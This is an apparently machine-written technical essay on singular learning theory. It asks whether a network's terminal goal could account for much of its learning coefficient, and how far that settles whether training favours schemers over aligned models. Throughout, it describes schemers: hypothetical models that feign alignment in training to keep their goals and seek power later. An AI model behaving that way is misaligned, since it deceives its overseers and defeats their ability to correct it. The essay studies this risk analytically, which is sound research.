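# How much of a large model's learning coefficient its goal could account for

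## Goals, simplicity and the volume of weight space

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights gradually to lower the loss, a score of how badly the network does on its training data. Many different settings of the weights give almost the same low loss. The learning coefficient measures how quickly the volume of those settings shrinks as the standard for "low" gets stricter. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, whose parameters can change without changing what the model computes.

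The learning coefficient matters to AI safety because of an argument about which goals training will produce. If two kinds of network pursue different goals but do equally well in training, training may tend to produce the kind that fills more of the space of possible weights. The strength of this argument depends on how much a network's goal affects its learning coefficient, compared with everything else the network knows and can do.

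### Terminal goals and schemers

A terminal goal is an outcome that an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else, as most people want money for what it buys. Some instrumental goals are useful for almost any terminal goal. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to Omohundro and Bostrom. A network's terminal goal would have to be somewhere in its weights. "Goal content" here means whatever in the weights determines which outcome the model pursues for its own sake, as distinct from its knowledge and planning skill.

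The worry about scheming is that a model may behave well as a means to some other goal. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, starts with AIs that pretend to be more aligned than they are, and narrows these to the ones that understand how they are being trained and aim to score well. A schemer is a model that aims to score well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. For example, a model whose terminal goal is to accumulate gold coins over the long run might work out that scoring well in training will keep it in use, with its goal intact, until it can pursue the coins. Until then, it would look just like a model that cared about the task.

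Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model that understands its situation and was trained with standard methods. His main reason is that many different goals could lead to scheming. If doing well in training is a good route to power, then gold coins, paperclips and many other goals all give a model reason to do well, while the goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific. He gives little independent weight to the further argument that schemers' goals are simpler, which is the argument that leads to the learning coefficient.

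### Hubinger's simplicity argument

In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2022) assumes training tasks so demanding that a model can only do well if it fully understands what its trainers want. Three kinds of model could then reach the same perfect score. An internally aligned model has the trainers' objective written into it as its own. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer, a short piece of structure that picks out the trainers' objective from what the model already knows and makes it the model's goal. A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, has some long-term goal of its own and pretends to share the trainers' objective.

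Since behaviour in training does not distinguish them, Hubinger turns to the inductive biases of training: its tendency to land on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. He considers one scenario in which the route through training decides the outcome and another in which training ends up in much the same place whatever the route. The simplicity argument belongs to the latter. It rests on a sum:

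complexity of the model = complexity of the world model + complexity of the optimisation procedure + complexity of the goal

The world model is the model's store of facts and concepts, and the optimisation procedure is how it finds ways to achieve a goal. All three kinds of model have to understand the same world and plan equally well, so Hubinger takes those two terms to be about the same for each and attributes the whole difference in complexity to the goal. For the internally aligned model, the goal term contains the entire training objective. For the corrigibly aligned model, it contains whatever the model needs to point to the right thing. The schemer can have any long-term goal, so its goal term can be as small as the simplest such goal allows. A more complicated training objective therefore makes the aligned models more complex but not the schemer.

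Hubinger calls this picture convenient to analyse and does not claim that real models will divide into three parts. He also grants that schemers are at a disadvantage on speed, because they have to reason from wanting gold coins to behaving well each time. He leaves the size of the effect open. In his phrase, alignment is some number of bits underwater, where each bit is a factor of two in favour of the schemer. He would regard ten bits (a factor of about a thousand) as manageable, but ten thousand bits might mean rebuilding the training process from scratch.

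The goal may not be the only difference between a schemer and an aligned model. Carlsmith points out in *Simplicity arguments*, a part of his report, that a schemer has to think about when to defect and why reward is useful, and that this thinking might take up extra parameters. Robert Kirk, commenting under Hubinger's post, argued that a schemer must fully represent the training objective and have some way of referring to it in order to plan to do well on it. An aligned model could then use the same reference as its goal, with hardly any extra parameters. Carlsmith reasons similarly, and estimates that a schemer would save only a minute fraction of a large model's parameters.

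Hubinger's sum is still useful even if one accepts these objections, because it describes two models that have the same knowledge and abilities and differ only in their goals.

### From short descriptions to large volumes

Hubinger uses "simple" to mean that the program the weights implement would be short if written out as code. Carlsmith calls this re-writing simplicity and prefers a notion closer to the network, the number of parameters the network uses to encode the program. Neither is a volume. The connection to volume comes from Hubinger's passing remark that simplicity is a matter of how much one has to aim to hit a particular thing in the space of all possible models.

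Every possible setting of a model's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The smaller a region of that space is, the less likely a randomly chosen point is to land in it, and the more bits it takes to specify. A region that fills half the space takes one bit, a region that fills a quarter takes two, and a region that fills 1/1,024 takes ten. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the complexity of a low-loss region this way, as minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the surrounding volume that it fills. Smaller regions take more bits because each weight has to be specified to more decimal places.

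Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn the idea into a theorem about two-part codes. A sender transmits a dataset by first naming a model and then sending the data in a code built on that model's predictions. The length of a model's name is the logarithm of the ratio between the total volume of weight space and the volume of weights that compute nearly the same thing, so models that occupy more volume get shorter names. Urdshals and colleagues prove that for n data points the overhead of this code grows as the learning coefficient times log n, plus smaller terms, provided that some setting of the weights matches the source of the data exactly. They also compressed Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that models with higher estimated coefficients tended to be harder to compress, which is some evidence that the coefficient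 tracks description length in real networks too.

None of this shows that a goal which is short to state in English or Python fills a large region of weight space. Carlsmith warns against what he calls trivial simplicity, where "simple" has come to mean "probable beforehand". Treating simplicity as volume comes close to this. If one measures volume by the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn, the volume of a region is the probability that a random draw lands in it. Calling schemers simple in this sense means calling them likely on a random draw, and the intuition that paperclips are a simpler idea than human values does not show that schemers are likely. Showing that would require measuring the volumes or finding some other argument about them.

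Random draws are relevant because of work by Mingard and colleagues, which Hubinger cites. They compared how often ordinary training finds a given solution with how often one would get it by drawing random weights and keeping only the draws that fit the data. The two probabilities were fairly close, but this doesn't settle whether training large models also resembles random sampling.

### The volume law

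Fix a weight setting w* at the bottom of a valley in the loss, and draw a ball around it small enough that no point inside has lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero, the volume follows a law due to Watanabe:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- ε is the loss tolerance, how far above the minimum the loss may rise for a weight setting still to count.
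- λ is the learning coefficient. When it describes the neighbourhood of one trained weight setting, as here, it is the local learning coefficient, or LLC.
- m is the multiplicity, a positive whole number, very often 1, in which case the logarithmic factor disappears.
- c is a positive constant that depends on the shape of the valley and does not change with ε.

With m equal to 1, halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ. Lau and colleagues interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. A lower λ therefore means more volume at small ε.

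An example with two weights illustrates the law. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The exponent of ε is 1, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second weight is free. With both weights kept between −1 and 1, the low-loss points then form a strip of width 2√ε and length 2. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = 1/2. The strip has about 13 times the area of the disc when ε is 0.01, and about 127 times when ε is 0.0001. This ratio keeps growing as ε shrinks, so the exponent matters more than the constant c once ε is small enough.

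Degeneracy, the freedom to change weights without changing the loss, comes in degrees, and more of it means a lower λ. The loss w₁²·w₂² is zero along both axes, and its low-loss area is 4√ε·(1 + ½ log 1/ε). Here λ is still 1/2, but m is 2. Lau and colleagues give the example w₁²·w₂⁴, where the loss is so flat in one direction that λ falls to 1/4. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) caution in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* against merely counting flat directions, because a count misses how flat they are.

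In the simplest cases, counting the constrained weights does give the learning coefficient. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet describes to Filan a model with ten weights whose loss near the minimum is a sum of eight squares. Each weight that the loss constrains quadratically contributes one half, and the other two weights are free, so the coefficient is 8/2 = 4.

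If the loss constrains all d weights in this way, λ = d/2, which is also the largest value λ can take. Near a minimum, a smooth loss rises at most in proportion to the square of the distance, so the low-loss region always contains a ball whose radius is proportional to √ε. In d dimensions the ball's volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), and the volume of the region containing it cannot shrink faster than that as ε falls. A network with a billion weights therefore has a learning coefficient of at most 500 million, and any degeneracy makes it smaller.

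### Two regions with the same loss

The volume law bears on which model one gets by way of Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over weight settings, and shifts probability towards the settings that predict the data well. After n samples, the probability it gives to a region of weight space depends on the region's free energy, F. The region's share of probability is proportional to e^(−F), so low free energy means high probability. Watanabe's free energy formula gives its leading terms:

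F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the loss per sample at the best point of the region, and λ is the learning coefficient there. Hoogland and colleagues also write out the next term, −(m − 1) log log n, followed by a remainder that stays bounded and includes the prior's contribution.

A rough calculation shows where log n comes from. Raising the loss by ε multiplies the probability of the data by e^(−nε), which is close to 1 when ε is well below 1/n and negligible when ε is well above it. The learner therefore in effect measures the volume of weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. By the volume law, this volume scales as n^(−λ), so its negative logarithm is about λ log n.

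If two regions, one holding an aligned model and the other a schemer, have exactly equal losses, the nL terms cancel. Ignoring the smaller terms, the odds in favour of the schemer are then n^Δλ to 1, where Δλ is the aligned model's coefficient minus the schemer's. With a million samples, a Δλ of one half, which is what freeing a single weight gives, makes the odds a thousand to one, or about ten of Hubinger's bits. A Δλ of 10 makes them 10^60 to one. If Δλ is negative, the odds favour the aligned model by the same rule.

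Equal loss is a strong condition, though. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a case where a simple, misaligned solution fits the data slightly worse than a complex, aligned one. The simple solution is more probable at first. But the advantage from better fit grows with the number of samples, n, while the advantage from simplicity grows only with log n, so the complex solution becomes more probable once n is large enough. At a trillion samples, a loss gap of one billionth of a nat per sample (a nat is about 1.44 bits) adds up to 1,000 nats, enough to outweigh a Δλ of 36. If a schemer's additional reasoning raises its loss by even that much, the comparison of volumes may not determine which solution is more probable.

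Where the losses are equal, two questions remain that are easily confused. The first is how large the goal share is, meaning the part of λ due to goal content divided by the whole of λ. A big enough network can make this share arbitrarily small. The second is how large the ratio between the two volumes is. That ratio depends on Δλ, the difference between the two models' coefficients, so the whole of λ doesn't affect it because whatever the models have in common cancels.

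## What it means for a goal to have a share of the learning coefficient

Even if someone could identify the weights in a trained network that fix its terminal goal, there would be more than one way to define their share of the learning coefficient λ. The coefficient describes the shape of a low-loss region in the space of all the weights, and there is no obvious way to divide that shape among individual weights.

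### Three readings of the share

The goal's standalone coefficient is the rate at which the volume of low-loss settings shrinks in the space where only the goal weights vary and every other weight keeps its trained value. It measures how precisely training has to set the goal weights, given the rest of the network.

One can also compare two whole models that are equally capable but have different goals. The coefficient difference, Δλ, is one model's learning coefficient minus the other's, and isn't a part of either. It can be zero even if each goal accounts for much of its model's coefficient, and it can be negative.

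The remaining reading takes the world model and the planning machinery as given. It starts with the coefficient of their weights when the goal weights are held at their trained values, then measures how much λ rises when the goal weights can vary too. This increase is the goal's added coefficient, and it comes closest to the complexity a pointer would add.

The volume argument depends on Δλ, rather than on the standalone or added coefficient, because the odds between two models with equal losses are roughly n^Δλ to 1. If two goals each add 500 to a coefficient of a million, each has a share of 0.05%, but Δλ could still be zero or much larger than 500.

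Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to change Δλ in an experiment. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to classify strings of brackets as properly nested or not. The training data left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but was not properly nested. A network could therefore get a perfect score in training either by checking the nesting or by checking that the numbers were equal, and only the omitted strings would show which rule it had learned. Neither rule is a goal, but as in Hubinger's argument, the two produce identical behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere.

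They then looked for training strings that would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's. Adding "almost nested" strings raised the estimated coefficient of networks that check nesting but hardly changed it for networks that count. When they trained 100 new networks on the data with these strings added, all of them learned to count, whereas some networks trained on the original data had learned to check nesting.

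A second set of strings, meant to raise the coefficient for counting, instead lowered both coefficients. The coefficient for nesting fell by more, and average accuracy on the omitted strings rose from 0.31 to about 0.50. The shift was in the intended direction, though not for the intended reason. Wang and Murfet hypothesize that ordinary training follows the Bayesian odds, and they take these results as support. But the added strings could also have influenced training in a way unrelated to the coefficients.

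### When the coefficients of parts add up

The loss a² + b² is the simplest case in which the learning coefficients of the parts add up to that of the whole. Holding b at 0 leaves a², and holding a at 0 leaves b². Each of these has coefficient 1/2, and the full loss has coefficient 1.

Learning coefficients add whenever the loss is a sum of two non-negative terms, K₁ and K₂, that share no weights. The total is below ε if both terms are below ε/2, and only if both are below ε. The low-loss volume therefore lies between V₁(ε/2)·V₂(ε/2) and V₁(ε)·V₂(ε), and both products scale as ε to the power λ₁ + λ₂, apart from logarithmic factors. Jaudon (2026) proves the general result in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*. Geometers call the learning coefficient the real log canonical threshold.

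Now take the loss a²b² at the origin. With b held at its trained value of 0, the loss is zero for every a. The low-loss volume therefore doesn't shrink as ε falls, and the standalone coefficient of a is 0. By symmetry, the standalone coefficient of b is also 0. But the coefficient for both weights together is 1/2, so all of it comes from their interaction.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a case of free directions that interact. One can move along either axis without raising the loss, but moving along one removes the freedom to move along the other. The perfect settings form only a cross in the plane, so two directions that each look free together provide only one degree of freedom.

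The coefficients of the parts can also sum to more than the coefficient of the whole. In a transformer, components called attention heads move information from one position in a text to another. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that two of a head's weight matrices, the value matrix and the output matrix, affect the network's output only through their product. If each matrix is a single number and the product should be 1, the loss is (ab − 1)². At a = b = 1, each weight has a standalone coefficient of 1/2, so the two sum to 1. The coefficient of the whole is only 1/2, because the settings with zero loss form a curve along which one weight grows as the other shrinks.

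In a head with an inner dimension of 64, this freedom has 64², or 4,096, dimensions. If the matrices have full rank and the loss constrains their product quadratically, adding their standalone coefficients overstates the total by 2,048.

A part can even have a larger coefficient than the whole. One example is the loss (b + x² + y² + z²)² at the origin. For any x, y and z, the loss is below ε only when b lies in an interval of width 2√ε, so the volume is proportional to √ε and λ is 1/2. If b is frozen at 0, x² + y² + z² has to be below √ε, which gives a ball of radius ε^(1/4) with volume proportional to ε^(3/4). Freezing b therefore raises the coefficient to 3/4, because changes in b can no longer offset changes in the other weights. Jaudon gives a similar example, x² + y² + z² + w³, where freezing w raises the threshold from 1 to 3/2. That function takes negative values, so it isn't a loss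 above its minimum, but its square could be one, with both thresholds halved.

The table treats b as the goal weight in each of these examples.

| Loss, and where the trained weights are | Standalone coefficient of b | Coefficient of the other weights, b held fixed | Coefficient of the whole | Added coefficient of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b², at the origin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| a²b², at the origin | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
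| (ab − 1)², at a = b = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (b + x² + y² + z²)², at the origin | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |

So unless the goal weights and the other weights contribute separately to the loss, "the goal accounts for 1% of the coefficient" has no definite meaning until we specify which of these figures it refers to.

### The most that k goal weights can add

Although the added coefficient can behave oddly, it has a simple upper limit. If k weights hold the goal, then

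λ(whole) ≤ λ(rest) + k/2

where λ(rest) is the coefficient of the remaining weights with the goal weights held at their trained values.

The limit follows from the volume law. Let K(r, g) be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, where r stands for the remaining weights and g for the k goal weights, whose trained values are g*. Near the trained setting, K is smooth and never negative. The square root of such a function changes by at most some constant C times the distance moved, so

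√K(r, g) ≤ √K(r, g*) + C·|g − g*|

If K(r, g*) is below ε/4 and g is within √ε/(2C) of g*, then the first term on the right is below √ε/2 and the second is at most √ε/2. Hence √K(r, g) is below √ε, and K(r, g) is below ε. The low-loss region therefore contains every such combination of r and g.

The suitable values of r fill a volume that scales as ε^λ(rest). The suitable values of g fill a k-dimensional ball, whose volume is proportional to ε^(k/2). The whole region contains the product of these two sets, whose volume scales as ε^(λ(rest) + k/2). The region's volume can't shrink faster than the volume of a set it contains, so λ(whole) is at most λ(rest) + k/2.

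The limit holds however strongly the goal weights interact with the rest of the network. In the a²b² example, the entire coefficient comes from interaction, and b still adds at most 1/2. If a pointer takes up 10,000 weights, it can add at most 5,000 to λ, no matter how many other weights use it.

There is no matching lower limit, as the last row of the table shows. The result also depends on k being small. If goal content is spread through the whole network, as some arguments suggest, then k equals d, the total number of weights, and the limit is just the d/2 that holds for any network.

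### From one model to two

The k/2 limit applies to each model separately. A limit on Δλ requires two more assumptions. First, λ(rest) is the same for both models, meaning that the loss constrains the rest of the network equally under both goals. Second, letting the goal weights vary does not bring either model's coefficient below λ(rest). Both coefficients then lie between λ(rest) and λ(rest) + k/2, so they differ by at most k/2.

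A small example shows how much depends on this assumption. Take one goal weight g and M other weights, m₁ to m_M, with the loss

g²(g − 1)² + g²(m₁² + … + m_M²)

The loss is zero at g = 1 if all the m weights are 0, and at g = 0 whatever the m weights are. So g acts like a switch that brings a module of M weights into use. With the switch on, the loss constrains g and all M weights, and λ is (M + 1)/2. With the switch off, it constrains only g, and λ is 1/2. The goal weight adds exactly 1/2 in both cases, as the limit allows, but Δλ is M/2. For a module of 1,000 weights and a million training samples, the odds in favour of the goal that leaves the module unused would be 10^3000 to one.

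Something like this could happen in a real model. If a schemer needs extra machinery for its strategic reasoning, as Carlsmith suggests, that machinery has to work correctly during training. An aligned model might have the same machinery but hardly use it, so training would leave many of the machinery's weights free. The effect could also be reversed if serving the trainers' objective directly requires more exact concepts than a schemer needs to imitate it.

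Hubinger's sum rules out both possibilities because Hubinger assumes that the models differ in complexity only through their goals. That may be roughly right, but even a small error could matter. Suppose that in a network with a billion weights, one goal constrains an extra 10,000 of the weights that don't hold the goal, or about one in 100,000. If the loss constrains them quadratically and independently, they add 5,000 to Δλ, which is the most that a pointer of 10,000 weights could add.

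### What the training loss leaves free

The learning coefficient λ measures only what the loss constrains, and the training loss is an average over the training data. A weight therefore adds nothing to λ if changing it never affects what the model does on training inputs, even if it completely changes what the model does after deployment.

If a schemer's goal changed from gold coins to paperclips, it would still have the same reason to behave well in training, so its loss might not change. The weights that distinguish coins from paperclips could then vary without affecting the loss. A schemer's goal might therefore take a lot of information to describe but contribute very little to its learning coefficient. This is a geometric version of Carlsmith's point that many different goals lead to scheming. An aligned model, by contrast, acts on its goal directly during training, so changing the goal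 would probably change its behaviour and raise the loss.

It is less clear how much freedom a schemer's goal weights have. They have to keep specifying some goal for which performing well is a good way to gain power. Small changes to the weights might switch the goal from coins to paperclips, but they might also leave the model with no coherent goal and hurt its performance. We would need to know how goals are arranged in weight space to tell which would happen.

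Δλ depends on the training data as well as on the pair of goals, as the bracket experiment illustrates. Adding training situations in which a coin-lover and a paperclip-lover act differently would make some of the free weights affect the loss.

Some goal weights might affect training behaviour only faintly. The strict definition of λ lets ε go to zero, so even a very faint effect eventually counts in full. Bushnaq and colleagues instead define a coefficient at a given tolerance,

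λ(ε) = ε · d(log V)/dε

which is the slope of log V against log ε at that tolerance. Their example is a single weight w with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If c is 0.1, the quartic term dominates at tolerances well above 0.0001, and λ(ε) is close to 1/4. At tolerances well below that, the quadratic term dominates and λ(ε) is close to 1/2. Since n training samples correspond to a tolerance of about 1/n, the amount of data partly determines how much a faint influence of the goal contributes.

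Bushnaq and colleagues replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, which is the average squared difference between the outputs of a network with altered weights and those of the original trained network. They want to find out how a network works, and the training loss can miss changes in what it computes. If a network isn't perfect, altered weights can do better on some inputs and worse on others, leaving the average training loss the same. The behavioural loss increases when this happens. Because it is stricter, it gives a learning coefficient at least as high as the ordinary one. It also has its minimum at the trained weights by definition, whereas real training often stops before reaching a minimum of the training loss.

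Bushnaq and colleagues compute the behavioural loss on the training inputs, so it too misses goal weights that matter only on other inputs. One could also compute it on those other inputs, including ones where coins and paperclips call for different actions, so that those weights count. Scherlis and Belrose's behavioural volume is another measure based on what a trained network does rather than how well it does it.

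The two measures are useful for different questions. A behaviour-based figure over a wide range of inputs measures how much information it takes to specify this particular model, with this particular goal. But a Bayesian learner updates only on the training data, so distinctions that the training loss doesn't penalise don't count against either model in the odds between an aligned model and a schemer. A behaviour-based figure for the schemer could therefore greatly overstate how hard it is for training to find a schemer of some kind.

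### Coefficients measured for parts of a network

Researchers have estimated standalone coefficients for parts of small language models. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced two variants of the local learning coefficient (LLC). The weight-refined LLC, which is the standalone coefficient, measures how the low-loss volume scales in the weights of a chosen component when all other weights are frozen. The data-refined LLC leaves all the weights free but computes the loss on a different set of data, such as computer code. Combining the two measures how tightly one kind of data constrains one component.

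They applied these measures to transformers with two layers of eight attention heads each, at many points during training. The heads' weight-refined LLCs were similar at first and then diverged. Heads that ended up with the same function tended to have curves of the same shape. In the second layer, the heads with low final values did things a simple rule can describe, such as matching brackets or continuing a sequence from earlier in the text. The heads with high values had memorised many common word combinations, and the more combinations a head had memorised, the higher its value tended to be. This is some evidence that the standalone coefficient tracks how much information a component holds.

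A component's coefficient can depend a good deal on which data the loss comes from. Wang and colleagues found that two induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, had almost the same weight-refined LLC at the end of training. When they computed the loss on code, one of the two had a clearly higher value. They then disabled each head in turn to see which predictions got worse. For the head with the higher value, these more often involved punctuation and special characters, as one would expect if it had specialised in code.

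These figures don't necessarily add up to the network's learning coefficient, as the small examples illustrate. Each figure is for one head with the other fifteen held fixed, so it leaves out whatever the heads do jointly. Bushnaq and colleagues show that the degrees of freedom of two non-interacting modules add up as long as the connections between them stay at zero. If one module feeds into the other, their degrees of freedom may not add up.

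The heads that Wang and colleagues studied do interact. They found that midway through training, some first-layer heads stopped handling simple word combinations on their own and began to support second-layer heads. One second-layer head came to rely on this support when matching nested brackets, but relied on it much less when the brackets weren't nested.

The estimates may also be inaccurate. Nobody knows the true coefficients of these components, and the estimator assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training. Wang and colleagues claim only that their estimates probably rank the heads in the right order. The goal share is a ratio, so a correct order is not enough to calculate it. *From Global to Local* (2025) estimated the coefficients of single heads again with two sampling methods, and warned that with a badly chosen step size the standard method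 might return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious sign of trouble.

Later work has relied more on how such measures change than on their size. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced susceptibilities, which are related to how fast a component's refined LLC changes as the data mix changes. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computed them for each attention head on 780,000 pairs of a context and its continuation.

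*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) studies networks that learn how colliding particles behave. The susceptibility for the attention heads alone went from positive to negative at about the time the model learned to handle collisions, while the susceptibility for the full model stayed flat. A measurement of the whole network may therefore not show a change in one part of it, which would make a small goal share hard to detect from total coefficients.

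Measuring the learning coefficient of the goal's own weights would avoid this difficulty, but it requires finding those weights first. Wang and colleagues could study individual attention heads because a transformer's architecture separates them. The architecture doesn't separate the weights that hold a goal from the rest, so measuring a goal's standalone coefficient has to start from a guess about which weights those are.

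## How large the learning coefficient of a real model is

The denominator of the goal share is the learning coefficient, λ, of the whole network, so measuring it doesn't require finding the goal's weights. But no one can directly compute the volume of a region with billions of dimensions, so researchers disturb the trained weights and infer λ from how much the loss rises.

### Estimating λ from disturbed weights

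The standard estimator comes from Lau and colleagues. It starts at the trained weights w* and has four steps.

1. Take many small steps through weight space. Each one moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of data, and adds random noise.
2. At every step, also pull the weights back a little towards w*, so that they stay in its neighbourhood. A number γ sets the strength of the pull.
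3. Once the loss has stopped climbing, average it over the remaining steps.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply the difference by nβ.

As a formula,

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the disturbed weights − loss at w*)

The hat marks an estimate, n is the number of data samples, and β is the inverse temperature. A smaller nβ makes the noise stronger relative to the slope of the loss, so the weights move further up the sides of the valley.

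The factor nβ follows from the volume law. If the walk is long enough and the pull is weak, the chance of finding the weights at a given setting is proportional to e^(−nβK), where K is the rise in loss there. The volume of settings with a rise close to K is proportional to K^(λ−1), leaving aside the logarithmic factor. The average rise is therefore λ/(nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives λ. In Murfet's example with ten weights, each of the eight constrained weights raises the loss by 1/(2nβ) on average and the two free weights don't raise it. The average total rise is 4/(nβ), so the estimate is 4.

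Watanabe's theory supports one particular temperature, β = 1/log n. With a million samples, this makes nβ about 72,000.

### Checks against known values

Testing the estimator requires networks whose true coefficient can be worked out on paper. The largest such networks are deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another with no nonlinear steps. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficients in 2024.

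Deep linear networks can be highly degenerate, because only the product of their matrices affects the output. A network of ten full-rank 1,000-by-1,000 matrices has 10 million weights, but the loss constrains only the million entries of their product. Its λ is 500,000, a tenth of the ceiling of 5 million.

Lau and colleagues generated several hundred deep linear networks at random, with up to 40 hidden layers and between about a thousand and 100 million weights. Their estimates of λ followed Aoyagi's values closely over the whole range, including when they first trained a network by gradient descent and then estimated λ where training ended, as one would with a real model.

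Furman and Lau (2024) report the same test in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, but note that Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, the lowest value among all the best weight settings, whereas the estimator measures the value near one of them. They expect the two to be close in these networks but do not know that they are. They also found that, on a small nonlinear network, the estimator agreed almost exactly with a slower sampling method that computes each step from the full dataset. This suggests that using small batches introduces little error there, but both methods could still be wrong about λ, since no one has derived the true value for a deep nonlinear network.

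For nonlinear networks, the estimates are far below the ceiling. Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1.9 million weights to recognise handwritten digits and got estimates of around 1,000, about a thousandth of the ceiling. The estimates varied very little over 80 training runs, but that doesn't rule out a consistent bias in the method.

The estimates seem to rank networks sensibly. Lau and colleagues found that ResNet18 image classifiers trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower estimates and were more accurate on new images. They recommend comparing estimates between similar networks because they cannot calibrate the absolute values.

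### Estimates for language models

Urdshals and colleagues applied a version of the estimator with adaptive step sizes to Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They set nβ to 30, so the estimate is 30 times the average rise in the loss, measured in nats per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). For the estimate to reach the largest model's ceiling of 3.45 billion, the loss would have to rise by an average of 115 million nats per token.

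In practice, the estimate can't go above about 325, whatever the true coefficient is, unless the disturbed networks do worse than guessing uniformly among tokens. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of only 10.8 nats.

The actual estimates are on the order of hundreds for models of all these sizes, and Urdshals and colleagues list them as unrealistic. Even an estimate of 100 means that the loss rose by 3.3 nats on average, so the probability the network gives to the correct next token has typically fallen by a factor of 28. The volume law doesn't cover networks this badly damaged, because it describes networks almost as good as the original.

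The estimate is therefore closer to the tolerance-dependent coefficient λ(ε) at a very coarse tolerance than to λ itself. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that the temperature acts as a kind of resolution setting, with a high temperature blurring the finer structure of the loss. They say that no one fully understands this effect yet. In theory the estimate shouldn't depend on the temperature, because the factor nβ compensates for it, but in practice it does. The only theoretically justified setting, β = 1/log n, was too small for stable estimates in their experiments.

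The pull towards w* may lower the estimates further. Consider a direction in weight space along which the loss rises as ½hx², where x is the distance moved and h is the curvature. It should contribute 1/2 to λ however small h is, as long as it isn't zero. With the pull included, a perfect sampler would give it

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

A direction's contribution is close to 1/2 only if its curvature h is much larger than γ/(nβ). Urdshals and colleagues set γ to 300, which makes γ/(nβ) equal to 10. A direction with a curvature of 0.01 then contributes 0.0005, so a million such directions contribute 500 in total instead of the correct 500,000.

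The settings for the linear networks were very different.

| | Largest linear networks (Lau and colleagues) | Pythia 6.9B (Urdshals and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 100 million | 6.9 billion |
| nβ | about 72,000 | 30 |
| Pull γ | 1 | 300 |
| Curvature at which a direction counts half | about 0.00001 | 10 |
| Steps per chain | 50,000 | 100 |
| Can one check the estimate against a true value? | Yes | No |

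Lau and colleagues warn that too few steps lead to underestimates and that a strong pull can obscure the shape of the loss. They recommend a γ between 1 and 10, and for the linear networks they used only the last tenth of each chain. Their advice comes mostly from linear networks and a simpler sampler, so it may not carry over exactly to Pythia. Still, the success on linear networks is little evidence that the Pythia figures are accurate.

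Urdshals and colleagues warn that these estimates may be systematically biased, and that some conditions behind the theory of the sampling method don't hold for all neural networks. They use the estimates to compare stages of a single model's training, with the same settings throughout. They hypothesize that the temperature doesn't distort such comparisons.

Published estimates seem to stop at around nine billion parameters, and there doesn't seem to be one for any frontier model. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) mentions work with the local learning coefficient and related methods on the Pythia models and on a nine-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. According to the paper, researchers working at this scale have had no independently identified mechanism to test the estimates on and no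 standard for how far the sampler may move the weights.

The Pythia figures also describe models trained only to predict text. If a model acquires a terminal goal through later training, such as reinforcement learning, its coefficient might be different. Urdshals and colleagues think such complications may not affect λ much, but they regard this as an open question.

### Compression as an independent check

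Because λ is linked to compression, measuring how compressible the Pythia models are offers a separate check on the estimates of λ. Urdshals and colleagues measured compressibility mainly by quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. For each stage of training, they looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 nats.

This critical number increased with the estimated λ. Over much of training the relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit), although the fits leave out some stages. Results for other kinds of compression were more mixed. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher estimated λ were mostly harder to compress, but for the 6.9-billion-parameter model the relationship flattened out late in training. When they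 removed attention heads at random, the loss changed too erratically for a comparison.

The straight lines are some evidence that the estimates track a real property of the networks. But both quantities generally increase over training, so we would expect a fairly strong correlation within a training run anyway. A good fit also doesn't show that the estimates have the right scale, because R² would be exactly the same if every estimate were too low by a factor of a million.

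It would be convenient to work backwards from the number of bits a network needs to its λ. Urdshals and colleagues give an approximate formula for the bits per weight at a tolerance ε:

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

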